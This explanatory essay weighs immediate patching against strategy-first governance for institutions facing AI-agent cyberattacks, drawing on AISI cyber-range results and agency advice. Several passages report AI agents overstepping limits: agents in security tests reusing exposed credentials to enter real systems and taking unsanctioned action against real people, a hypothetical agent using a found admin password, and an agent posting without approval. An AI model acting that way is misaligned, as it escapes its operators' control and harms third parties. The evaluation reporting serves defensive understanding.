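# Patch Now or Plan First: How Institutions Should Prepare for Autonomous AI

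## The choice facing institutions as AI agents spread

Autonomous AI systems, or AI agents, pursue a goal over many steps and act on other systems with little human direction. For example, an agent might log into a billing program, find an error, rewrite the code and keep testing until the bills come out right, while a chatbot that only explains how to correct the error is not an agent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, similarly describes agents in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) as systems that go beyond creating content and "make decisions in response to changing conditions".

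Organizations use AI agents for office work, programming and finding flaws in their own software. Attackers use them to break into computer networks, and agents became much better at this during 2026. This improvement matters most to institutions that many people depend on: government agencies, hospitals, banks, water and power utilities, and AI developers. These institutions run a lot of software written by others, some of it very old, and few can close for a month to repair it. AI developers have a further problem, because they run their newest agents on their own networks before anyone else does.

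People disagree about what institutions should do first to prepare for AI agents. Some say institutions should immediately start repairing the weaknesses they already know about. Others say they should first decide what they most need to protect, who is responsible for it, and which systems to replace instead of repairing. Knowing how a software repair reaches the institution that needs it makes the disagreement easier to follow.

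### How a flaw is fixed, and where the time goes

Imagine a hospital whose patients book appointments through a website that runs on PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Years ago, a programmer made a mistake in PHP's own code that lets an oddly formed web request make the server run any commands the request contains. The mistake does no harm as long as nobody notices it.

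A security researcher who finds the flaw will usually report it privately to PHP's maintainers, who will write a patch, a change that removes one known weakness in software. An attacker who finds it will tell nobody and write an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to get in.

Once the maintainers publish the patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the weakness, and attackers do so. Meanwhile, the hospital has to hear about the patch, work out which of its servers run PHP, test the new version with its booking software, find an hour at night when the site can go down, install the patch and check that it worked. This whole process, from finding the weakness in one's own systems to checking the fix, is called remediation.

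Suppose that attackers have a working exploit on day 3, the maintainers publish a patch on day 10, and a hospital installs it on day 40. The exploit window, which runs from when attackers can use a weakness until a given organization repairs it, is 37 days in this case. Faster work by the maintainers could have shortened it by at most seven days. The hospital took the other 30 days to install the patch, and better tools for discovering flaws or writing patches would not reduce that delay.

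Those dates are invented, but the real figures are no better. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists software flaws that attackers are known to have used. In June 2026, the trade publication CyberScoop quoted two CISA officials citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days.

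On Tuesday, October 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that a worldwide repair effort was already under way and that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. The Thursday deadline was in keeping with a directive that CISA had issued in June. As Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, the directive gives civilian federal agencies three calendar days to deal with the most serious flaws by fixing the affected software, disabling it or taking it off the internet.

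The last two options are forms of hardening other than patching. Hardening means reducing the ways a system can fail or an attacker can get into it, by patching, removing exposure, limiting access or isolating parts from one another. Our imaginary hospital could take its booking page down and take bookings by phone until it installed the patch. This would be less convenient, but it would close the exploit window weeks early.

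AI has so far sped up the vendor's end of this process more than the hospital's. In November, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He also said that the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). Each patch makes users safer only after they install it. Experts had not at that point seen a matching rise in exploitation.

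### How quickly agents have improved at attack

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models. Some of its tests use cyber ranges. AISI describes these as simulated networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts build so a model can attempt a whole attack by itself.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model had finished it until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* then reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts, completing 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The range had no active defenders,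 and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, vulnerable systems to which it already had network access, and said that it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. According to the news site The Decoder, a later version of the model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also cleared the second range that AISI had at the time.

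AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the newer models then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

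The institute needed a harder test, so it spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for malicious activity. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its architecture. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for the model to find. A model started with a network connection but no password, and had to obtain the credentials of the research domain's chief administrator account.

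Two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy cyber range. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April. The same week, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience.

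The test's conditions matter a good deal for what an institution should conclude from it. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop public users from carrying out such attacks. No human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. A router configuration error let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several other conditions. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines ran with patches from before September 2026. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that real organizations accumulate.

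Most of these conditions made the attack easier, but the absence of users and old equipment probably made it harder, since many real break-ins begin with careless staff or forgotten servers. In April, AISI had advised organizations to attend to basics such as security updates, access controls, careful configuration and logging. A hospital that followed that advice well would resemble Zero Energy more than The Last Ones, and the two Astra models got through Zero Energy every time. This is decent evidence that good configuration alone will not keep such a model out of an unmonitored network, though it is weak evidence about a network with competent people on duty.

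Safeguards offer less lasting protection than they appear to, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to strip them out. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, an open-weight model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra on cyber tasks would arrive between about March and June 2027, since OpenAI launched Astra in November 2026. The lag may not hold, however. AISI cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in capability.

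### Attackers' agents and an institution's own

An institution faces two separate dangers from agents, and they call for partly different work.

One threat is an outsider who uses an agent to attack. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Many of the attackers combine cheap open models with software frameworks that security testers wrote for legitimate use. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agents search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run, though for now they also make enough noise on a network for defenders to detect them easily. GAO describes a similar incident from February, in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker got into devices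 with stolen credentials because the devices had weak passwords and no second login check.

The other danger is that an institution's own agent does something nobody authorized. Suppose the hospital gives an agent access to its booking system to reschedule appointments. The agent runs into a restriction, finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to carry on. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did something similar during security tests in the summer of 2026. They got into real systems, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. AISI also reported that during one of its routine cyber tests, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". These were tests of hacking ability, so they provide little evidence of how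 often an agent would misbehave while rescheduling appointments.

Some repairs, such as deleting the old file with the password in it, help against both dangers. But an institution's own agent starts on the inside with a valid login. Someone has to decide what that login should allow, who reads the record of what the agent did, and who has the authority to stop it at two in the morning, because no patch can settle those questions.

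### What the disagreement is about

Strategy-first governance means settling priorities, responsibilities and the intended end state before committing most resources to fixes. The word "most" matters because almost nobody proposes only plans or only patches.

CISA's June directive requires both prompt patching and planning. It sets remediation deadlines of 3 to 60 days, depending on the flaw. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it also requires agencies to revise their policies for managing vulnerabilities, define roles and responsibilities, and keep identifying the equipment they own. CISA (2026) presented the directive as a way to fix high-risk flaws rapidly "while deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities", so even its patching rules involve some strategy. GAO's list of 16 policy options is similarly mixed. It includes better use of fundamental security practices, human authorization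 for consequential actions by AI tools, and a senior official for privacy risks. GAO presents these as options to choose from and leaves readers to decide their order, which is the hard part.

The dispute is about whether to patch or plan first, and how to divide limited staff, money and political attention. A hospital with four security engineers has about 80 working days of their time each month. If patching takes 60 of those days, 20 remain for working out which systems the wards cannot do without, or for preparing to replace the old records system. If the number of patches doubles, patching alone would need 120 days. Even a hospital that strongly believes in patching would then have to choose which patches to leave undone. Its director may also get only one serious discussion of security with the board each year, and can use it to ask for emergency staff or a new records system, but probably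 not both. Legislatures and ministries face the same problem on a larger scale.

Those who favor hardening now would give nearly all 80 days to known weaknesses, because attackers are already using them and fixes exist. Supporters of strategy-first governance would protect the planning days, even if some weaknesses stayed open longer, because they expect the hospital would otherwise spend every future month on repairs. A third group would first secure the people, information and authority the hospital needs to change course later, because they think nobody knows what agents will be able to do in a year.

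Much of this choice depends on questions of fact. The case for giving faster patching 80 days weakens if it prevents few break-ins. If hospitals that set time aside for planning produce documents that nobody opens in an emergency, it makes more sense to cut the planning days.

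## The case for hardening now

People who want institutions to start hardening at once argue mainly that planning takes too long. Attackers with AI can use a new weakness within hours or days, while an institution may need months to agree on a plan. They say security staff already know which fixes help most, and that those fixes would help whatever AI can do next. Making the fixes also teaches an institution things about its systems that a planning exercise would miss, and a plan built around today's models will be out of date when the next ones appear. If all of this is true, a hospital has little to lose by starting tonight, and waiting may do it serious harm.

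### What the NCSC and the security industry advised

On May 1, 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, set out the official British version of this argument in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*. Organizations build up technical debt, a backlog of problems, when they put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Whitehouse argued that skilled people could now use AI to exploit that backlog on a large scale. He therefore expected a "forced correction", in which vendors would rush to fix old flaws and everyone else would have to install the updates.

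Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports the advice in full. Organizations should find everything they expose to the public internet and patch it first, then work inward through cloud services to the machines on their own premises. They should turn on hot patching, which installs a fix without interrupting service, wherever a supplier offers it. Otherwise they need a process for installing frequent updates in bulk and a method of triage to decide which problems to handle first. Flaws that attackers are already using take priority.

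Whitehouse also wrote that "patching alone will not always suffice" because vendors no longer issue updates for some old systems, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reported. Organizations would have to replace those systems or get them back under support. The NCSC asked technology companies for memory safety, which rules out a common class of software flaws, and for containment, which limits the damage from flaws that remain. Whitehouse later appeared on Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, a podcast episode about why organizations need to do more than "patch faster".

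The security industry gave similar advice after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrote a guide for chief information security officers, the executives responsible for an organization's security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) lists 11 actions, each with a starting date and a time to finish. Six of them show the range:

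| When to start | Action | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| This week | Have AI agents review the organization's own code | Ongoing |
| This week | Prepare to triage and install a continuous flow of patches | 45 days |
| This week | Form a group from security, legal and engineering to approve new defenses quickly | 6 months |
| This month | List all systems and shut down those nobody needs | 90 days |
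| This month | Divide up the network, restrict outgoing traffic and strengthen logins | 6 months |
| Within 6 months | Set up a permanent team to find and fix flaws | 12 months |

The Alliance admitted that this timetable might be unrealistic for some organizations. *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026), by the Alliance's chief analyst, gives a shorter list. It recommends that organizations find out what software they run, patch it faster, and divide their networks so that one break-in does not expose everything. It urges those that cannot do all of this at once to start small.

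### Attackers will not wait for a plan

The argument from speed predates Mythos. In March 2026, three security figures described it in CyberScoop's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*: Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant; Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command; and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies.

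Stamos's example was Patch Tuesday, the day each month when Microsoft releases updates. Turning an update into an exploit used to take a sophisticated attacker. Stamos expected an AI agent to do this overnight: "Patch Tuesday, exploit Wednesday." Mandia said that his new company, Armadin, had built agents that could, in under an hour, evade the software that watches machines for intruders. When Armadin tested a large company with a strong security team, it found a serious weakness in every application it tried.

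Stamos thought AI might need another six months to a year to produce sophisticated exploits on demand. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had written 181 working exploits in a test on the Firefox browser. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed two in several hundred attempts. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a tracking project's estimate that the usual time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation is less than a day in 2026. A hospital cannot keep up with that if it waits for a monthly security committee meeting to discuss each flaw.

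Mandia sells AI security, so he has a commercial interest in alarming people. But AISI sells nothing, and its tests also show agents improving very quickly. The argument that faster exploits lead to more harm is weaker. The Alliance concedes in an appendix that faster exploitation has not yet brought a proportional rise in damage, and many of the worst recent incidents began with stolen passwords, deceived employees or compromised suppliers. Counts of new flaws can also mislead. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos, but the Alliance says only three deserved an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. If records of break-ins show that newly published flaws account for a small and steady share of them while exploits keep getting faster, speed matters less than Stamos and Mandia think.

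There is also a limit to how fast anyone can patch. Dave Farquhar spent four years patching systems for the US Air Force, fixed about 900,000 vulnerabilities and missed one deadline by less than a day. Even so, his average fix took about 21 days (Farquhar, 2026, *Why Johnny Can't Patch*). That is about half the median in Verizon's figures, but still far too slow against an attacker who needs one day.

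Working faster than that takes preparation. In *How to fix a bug in a fix*, Silvanovich (2026), writing for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, describes six stages between a bug report and a working repair: assessing the report, writing the patch, testing it, getting approval from partners such as mobile carriers, delivering it and sometimes restarting the machine. Some large vendors have a separate, faster route for emergencies. Silvanovich urges other vendors to decide how they would handle an urgent flaw before they receive a report of one, which is a narrow form of planning.

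### Familiar fixes help in most futures

Supporters of hardening see its main advantage over strategy as being that the money is well spent even if the hospital is wrong about the future of AI. A second login check can stop an outsider with a stolen password, and it can also stop the hospital's own AI agent if the agent comes across a password. Backups help after an extortion attack, and they help equally when an agent deletes the wrong records or an update goes badly. Once the hospital shuts down an exposed server, no attacker can get in through it, however capable.

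The best evidence for hardening now comes from attacks that general precautions stopped. In 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a component that a huge number of programs used to keep logs. The public exploits made the victim's server fetch malicious code from another machine. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, egress filtering, which restricts the outside machines that a server may contact, blocked all of these exploits. Organizations that already had this filtering had some protection before they knew about the flaw.

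Mogull points to a similar result from Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a successful remote attack, because defenses built up over years blocked it. It succeeded only when it already had access to the machine. This is encouraging, but the kernel has had far more expert attention than a hospital's booking system, and the test is now eight months old. The newer Astra models have since beaten a network that AISI had deliberately hardened, though in a different kind of test.

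Familiar measures can also conflict. Some organizations wait before installing a new version, in case an attacker has tampered with it. The Alliance acknowledges that this waiting period "directly competes with the need to patch faster". A hospital that adopts both pieces of advice has to decide which systems to patch quickly and which to patch after a wait, so it needs to know which systems matter most.

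Other weaknesses have no quick fix. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, warns that AI will keep finding flaws that are effectively impossible to patch, and recommends dividing up the network and monitoring it closely to compensate. A hospital can do that soon, but it must first work out which machines need to communicate. If it misses a connection, laboratory results may stop reaching the wards.

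Stamos goes further, saying that much of the world's basic software may not be secure against AI that searches for bugs. Engineers would then have to rebuild it, and he says nobody is doing that. He tells defenders to assume that patching will not be enough, and to concentrate on stopping intruders from spreading and staying. Adamski complains that security chiefs are adding AI to existing operations without considering the larger problem. So two of the three people who warned most strongly about speed also want something much bigger than a round of repairs.

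Researchers could test, at least for now, whether familiar fixes work by comparing break-ins at similar organizations with and without them. They could repeat the comparison as models improve. If the difference in break-ins shrank with each generation of models, an institution would have good reason to spend less on familiar fixes and more on replacing its systems.

### Starting small, and what it teaches

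In *Small Wins* (1984), the psychologist Karl Weick makes a more general case for starting with something limited. He argues that people often describe social problems as so large that they can no longer act on them. He draws on the Yerkes-Dodson law, under which performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines, with the decline coming sooner on difficult tasks. Very alarmed people notice less, fall back on old habits and struggle to learn new responses. A hospital board that has just heard that AI can break into any network may be in a similar state.

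Weick's remedy was the small win, "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". For example, William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, had a mandate to clean up the whole environment but began with water pollution, because he had found an 80-year-old law he could use against cities. He announced five lawsuits on the agency's first day. The quick progress that followed gave the agency a reputation for competence, and further successes built on it.

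Small wins also survive interruption. Weick borrows a fable about someone who must count a thousand sheets of paper and loses count at every interruption. Counting straight through, the person could have to recount as many as 999 sheets. Making stacks of ten and combining them into stacks of a hundred limits the recount to 27 sheets and stacks. Hospital security staff, who must stop other work when an emergency patch arrives, might well prefer ten short projects to one three-year program.

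Weick also compared small wins to "miniature experiments" that uncover resources and obstacles nobody could see before. Hardening seems to work this way. *The Last Hurdle* (fatherlinux, 2026), written by a Red Hat employee, describes 25 to 30 conversations with companies that use Red Hat's version of Linux. Many had concluded on their own that the final hurdle was getting finished patches into production. Some private companies had begun to ask about air gaps, which keep machines off outside networks entirely, though no rule required them.

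Planning would sometimes have been an easier way to learn. In one week of November 2026, companies had to deal with serious flaws in Java, Nginx, Ruby and PHP. Farquhar discovered that week that Oracle, which maintains Java, had moved from quarterly to monthly updates, and that these were not cumulative, so anyone who had missed October's had to install two. He also learned that PHP releases updates every four weeks on a Thursday. By his account, only the Nginx and Ruby flaws were complete surprises. A hospital that had spent an afternoon in the summer reading release schedules would have known when to keep staff free for the Java and PHP updates.

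Weick's own paper contains reasons for caution. He quotes an account of Ruckelshaus's lawsuits in which "the homework had been meticulously done". He also accepts that alarm can improve performance when people have already decided what to do and practiced it thoroughly. Security teams have installed patches for decades, so fear may do little harm to that work. His argument applies better to unfamiliar work, such as supervising a hospital's first AI agents.

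Weick cites a study of rayon factories in which minor technical changes produced more than two thirds of the fall in production costs. But 10 to 15 years after a major change, the supply of useful minor ones had nearly run out. Institutions may likewise run out of useful small repairs to an old records system.

Starbuck (1983) is much more pessimistic about learning by doing. *Organizations as Action Generators* argues that organizations mostly act without reflection and then invent problems and threats to justify what they did. They adjust in small steps that make sense to senior managers, and so they "change too little and inappropriately". If Starbuck is right, a hospital could install patches every week for ten years and learn almost nothing. Weick relies largely on success stories, which cannot show how often small wins lead nowhere. A fairer test would follow organizations that began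 with quick fixes and count how many later changed the systems or habits that kept producing the flaws.

### How quickly plans go stale

The Cloud Security Alliance advises security chiefs to treat long-term goals as "a quarter away at most". It had to add several developments to its guidance in the two weeks between the first draft and the May release, including a website that used public AI models to write exploits for known flaws. AISI's cautious April finding about small, weakly defended systems was out of date by December, so a hospital that had based a two-year plan on it would now have to rewrite the plan.

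Supporters of hardening add that the danger may be concentrated in the next few years. deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects AI eventually to make code harder to exploit than ever, and calls the time until then "a critical window of risk". A repair during that window would be worth more than the same repair afterward. But estimates of its length vary widely. Mandia spoke of a year or two, and Stamos of at least two years if engineers start rewriting code seriously. At the same conference, Wright, a speaker from the training organization SANS, suggested that things might improve in three to seven years. A hospital can postpone planning for one hard quarter but hardly for five years, and the Alliance itself warns that burned-out staff are a security risk.

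Only some parts of a plan depend on the state of AI. Estimates of what attackers can do go out of date quickly, but the list of systems a hospital's wards depend on changes when the hospital changes, and so does the name of the person who may take the booking page offline at night. The Alliance wants security chiefs to keep this kind of list, of an organization's "crown jewels", and its timetable includes a 12-month project despite the advice about quarters. The Alliance and Mogull both compare the present to the year 2000 problem, when programmers had to repair software that stored years as two digits. Mogull says that effort succeeded because it was treated as a systemic problem with a hard deadline and national resources, which sounds closer to strategic planning than to starting work tonight.

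Anyone with access to security plans from early 2026 could check how much of each plan had to be discarded after Mythos and again after Astra. If most of the content survived, the claim that plans become outdated would be wrong. But nobody could use this check to decide how much risk this winter's patients should bear so that the hospital can have safer systems in three years. Some people would favor hardening now solely to spare current patients that risk.

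## The case for strategy first

Supporters of strategy-first governance mostly accept their opponents' claims about the speed of attacks but doubt that faster repair is the answer. They argue that a hospital knows of more flaws than it can fix, so choosing the right ones matters more than hurrying. Patches remove flaws one at a time while vendors keep shipping new ones of the same kind, and measures adopted in a rush tend to stay in place. Security staff often lack the authority to shut down a dangerous system, and some dangers come from suppliers that hospitals don't control.

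### Choosing what to repair

Chris Atkinson of PA Consulting warns in Computer Weekly's *AI won't break your security, but your governance might* that organizations may soon face hundreds of new flaws in old systems within weeks, far more than they can handle. Attackers use only a small proportion of published flaws, so fixing the right ones could prevent most of the harm. But many organizations cannot choose well because they do not know which of their systems are critical or whether their main suppliers are ready.

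Suppose our hospital receives 300 patches in a month and can install 100. If its engineers install them in the order they arrive, they will get through about a third of the patches for intensive care and about a third of those for the canteen's menu screens. With a ranked list of systems, they could finish intensive care first. They need help to write that list, since they may not know how long each ward can work with paper records instead of computers.

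Aspen Digital, the technology program of the Aspen Institute, gives this job to an organization's leaders. Its paper, which followed the announcement of Mythos, argues that "cybersecurity should begin with risk management and governance" because people and policies are almost always the biggest barrier to rapid security upgrades. It offers boards and executives 11 questions, with descriptions of good and bad answers. The first is how long the organization would need to recover if all its critical systems went down tomorrow morning, and whether anyone has tested this. "Weeks" is a bad answer. Another is how quickly staff can patch a critical flaw, which should take hours. Boards should also expect a list of outside suppliers, ranked by how much each one's failure would harm the organization.

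Ready-made rules for hardening are less help once urgent flaws outnumber the hours available to fix them, because a national catalog does not show which server a hospital's wards need most. The rules work well for laptops and browsers, and hardening's supporters can argue that they let a hospital start without direction from its board. The KEV catalog already lists flaws that attackers use, and the NCSC's advice to begin with systems on the public internet is free to adopt. Aspen Digital itself recommends automatic updates on every device that supports them, which requires hardly any staff time and no ranking.

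### One flaw or a whole class

The way programs use memory shows the difference between fixing a flaw and removing a class of flaws. A program keeps its data in numbered slots. The hospital's booking software, written in the language C, might set aside 20 slots for a patient's surname and then copy in whatever the patient types. Someone who types 200 characters would overwrite the next 180 slots, which may determine which instructions the program runs next. An attacker can choose the extra characters so that the program runs the attacker's commands.

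A patch would add a check on the length of the surname, but it would do nothing for the address field or any other place where a programmer forgot the same check. A memory-safe language makes such checks automatically. In Rust, for example, the compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program) rejects many unsafe uses of memory and adds checks that stop the program if somebody enters too much text. Prossimo's *What is memory safety and why does it matter?* lists Rust, Go, Java and Python as memory-safe, and C and C++ as not memory-safe.

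These flaws make up around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, according to *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank IFP to rewrite important shared software in Rust.

Google's Android is good evidence of what changing programming languages can do. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and that Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in them, which it caught before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. People have had less time to find flaws in the newer code, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In 2025, memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Rust also saved engineers work. They reversed medium and large changes about a quarter as often as in C++, and code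 review took about 25% less time.

Jen Easterly, who directed CISA from 2021 to 2025, thinks the whole software industry needs this kind of change. She argues that the United States has a software quality problem and that the cybersecurity industry exists largely to compensate for it. In her *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Cybersecurity*, she blames economics. Most buyers cannot tell whether software is secure, so vendors compete on price, convenience and speed to market, and leave customers to pay for break-ins. In an interview with Sullivan and Finer (2026), *America's Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software*, she said decades of repairs had produced "a big rickety mess". She said the Chinese military hackers who got into American power and water systems used ordinary defects in routers and firewalls and did not need exotic weapons.

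Easterly wants software to be secure by design, meaning that vendors build and test it for security from the start. At CISA she ran a campaign in which hundreds of vendors signed a voluntary pledge to do this. She also wants large customers to demand safer products and the law to make vendors liable for insecure ones, while protecting those that develop software responsibly. She thinks that replacing old code used to be too expensive and risky, and that AI can now make it affordable.

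Some early evidence supports that. Google used AI to rewrite giflib, a C image-processing library, in Rust. The new version ran as fast as the old one, though the AI translation needed continuing human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). IFP proposes to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030 for about $100 million, or a dollar a line. That would be very cheap, but one image library is little evidence of what it would cost to replace a hospital's records system.

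Removing one class of flaws also leaves the others. The Log4j logging component is written in Java, a memory-safe language, so rewriting C code would not have prevented its 2021 flaw. IFP expects attackers to turn to other methods, such as deceiving employees, as memory flaws become rarer. Rust code can also have memory-safety flaws. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team used AI to find several in the code that comes with the language, parts of which have to bypass Rust's protections.

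A bigger difficulty is that our hospital does not write its own booking software. It can press its supplier for a safer version, but then it has to install that version, and IFP admits that its plan does not solve slow installation. The hospital would eventually have fewer patches to install, but the number would not fall this winter. The argument for redesign is therefore much stronger for Google, Microsoft and other developers than for the institutions that buy from them.

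### Stopgaps that nobody revisits

An interim measure is a rule or fix meant to last only until a fuller solution exists. Supporters of putting strategy first worry that such measures will reduce the pressure to find that solution.

In April, Anthropic released Mythos to a small group of organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) think this was useful, but they warn in *Beyond Glasswing* that an adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, does not give institutions a strategy for using it.

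They compare it to China's "zero Covid" policy. China kept the virus under control for about two years, and people could travel freely inside the country. But China did not use that time well enough. Its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones, and too few vulnerable elderly people took them. When the policy ended, a wave of deaths followed.

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University make a similar complaint about the US government in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026). The government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and later revoked the controls. They call blocking individual models a quick fix because other companies soon catch up. They would rather the government measured the country's exposure to attack, tested how systems perform under attack and shortened recovery times.

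Temporary arrangements can also become permanent inside an organization without anyone noticing. In *Scaling Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen argues that security has rested for 30 years on three assumptions: that sophisticated attacks are expensive, that a login belongs to a person, and that a human checks important decisions. AI undermines all three, and nobody has been responsible for revisiting them. A company might discover that it automated its approval of software changes two years ago without deciding that this was wise. Nguyen proposes that each company's board keep a written register of the company's security assumptions and review it every year.

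But a permanent measure does no harm if it is a good one. A second login check that the hospital adopts in a panic will still be useful in ten years. When staff introduce a measure that will age badly, they can write down an expiry date and a responsible person. Plans suffer from neglect too. At the doubling rate that AISI estimated in February, the length of security tasks that AI can complete would grow nearly sixfold between one of Nguyen's annual reviews and the next.

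However, an expiry date on a stopgap does not give anyone time to build its replacement. A hospital could reach the date, find its engineers busy with new emergencies, and extend the stopgap for another year. This can lead to a capability trap, in which urgent work displaces improvements that would have reduced urgent work later.

### Decisions that security staff cannot make

When attackers began exploiting the PHP flaw in October, an engineer at our hospital might have wanted to take the booking page offline at once. That would have cancelled or delayed appointments, and an engineer who acted without permission could have lost their job over a false alarm. Aspen Digital writes that security leaders often know exactly what to do but lack the authority, budget or political capital to do it. Bradley Smith, a security executive at the vendor BeyondTrust, describes the same obstacle in Manufacturing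 Business Technology's *The Industry Is Having Five Conversations About Glasswing*. He cites the research firm IANS, which found that organizations struggled to install patches on systems they could not take offline without executive approval, and that producing the patches was not the main constraint.

Aspen Digital suggests that executives approve five or six emergency actions in advance, choosing ones where a false alarm would do less harm than waiting even 15 minutes for a human. Security software could then isolate an infected machine or cancel a suspicious login by itself. The paper also says that before deploying their organization's own AI agents, managers should limit the damage the agents can do and make sure a human can override them. Nguyen gives an example from March 2026, when an agent at Meta posted incorrect guidance on an internal forum without its operator's approval. A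 second employee followed the guidance and posted sensitive data, which stayed exposed for nearly two hours.

Someone also has to decide which risks to accept. A hospital may own a scanner that still works but runs on software its maker no longer updates. Aspen Digital considers this acceptable if staff know about the machine, have protected it in other ways and have a plan to replace it. An engineer can explain the danger, but someone responsible for patients should decide whether to accept it or go months without a scanner.

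This is the most convincing part of the case for strategy, but it requires very little planning. A board can approve six emergency actions in one meeting, and staff can keep patching while it meets. Aspen Digital does not ask them to stop, and after its questions for the board, its paper lists 13 technical steps to take now, including strengthening logins and shutting down exposed systems that nobody needs.

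### Problems that no hospital can solve alone

Even a well-run hospital depends on software that its suppliers got from someone else. Ee and Kraprayoon point to LiteLLM, a software package that many AI agent systems use. Attackers slipped malicious code into it to steal login details from anyone who installed it. Installing every new release immediately would have increased a hospital's exposure to that attack. They also cite the security firm Mandiant's finding that the four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edges of networks, which many industries buy from the same few makers.

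Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want a government program that would decide which defenders to help first. They would put water, energy, transport and communications ahead of most of what the US government counts as critical infrastructure, a category that includes shopping malls. They would also consider recovery times, since a well-protected power grid might be running again in hours while a damaged water plant could take days. The program would turn AI models into tools that these operators can use, and send engineers to help install them. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, already runs a small version of this. It is spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and one team is building digital copies of hospital networks to test the tools on.

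Private companies are unlikely to do all this unprompted. Ee and Kraprayoon say that security vendors have little reason to build products for small, varied customers with limited budgets. IFP sees a similar gap in shared open-source software, where each company has an incentive to secure its own code, but the volunteers who maintain the common libraries lack the money to rewrite them.

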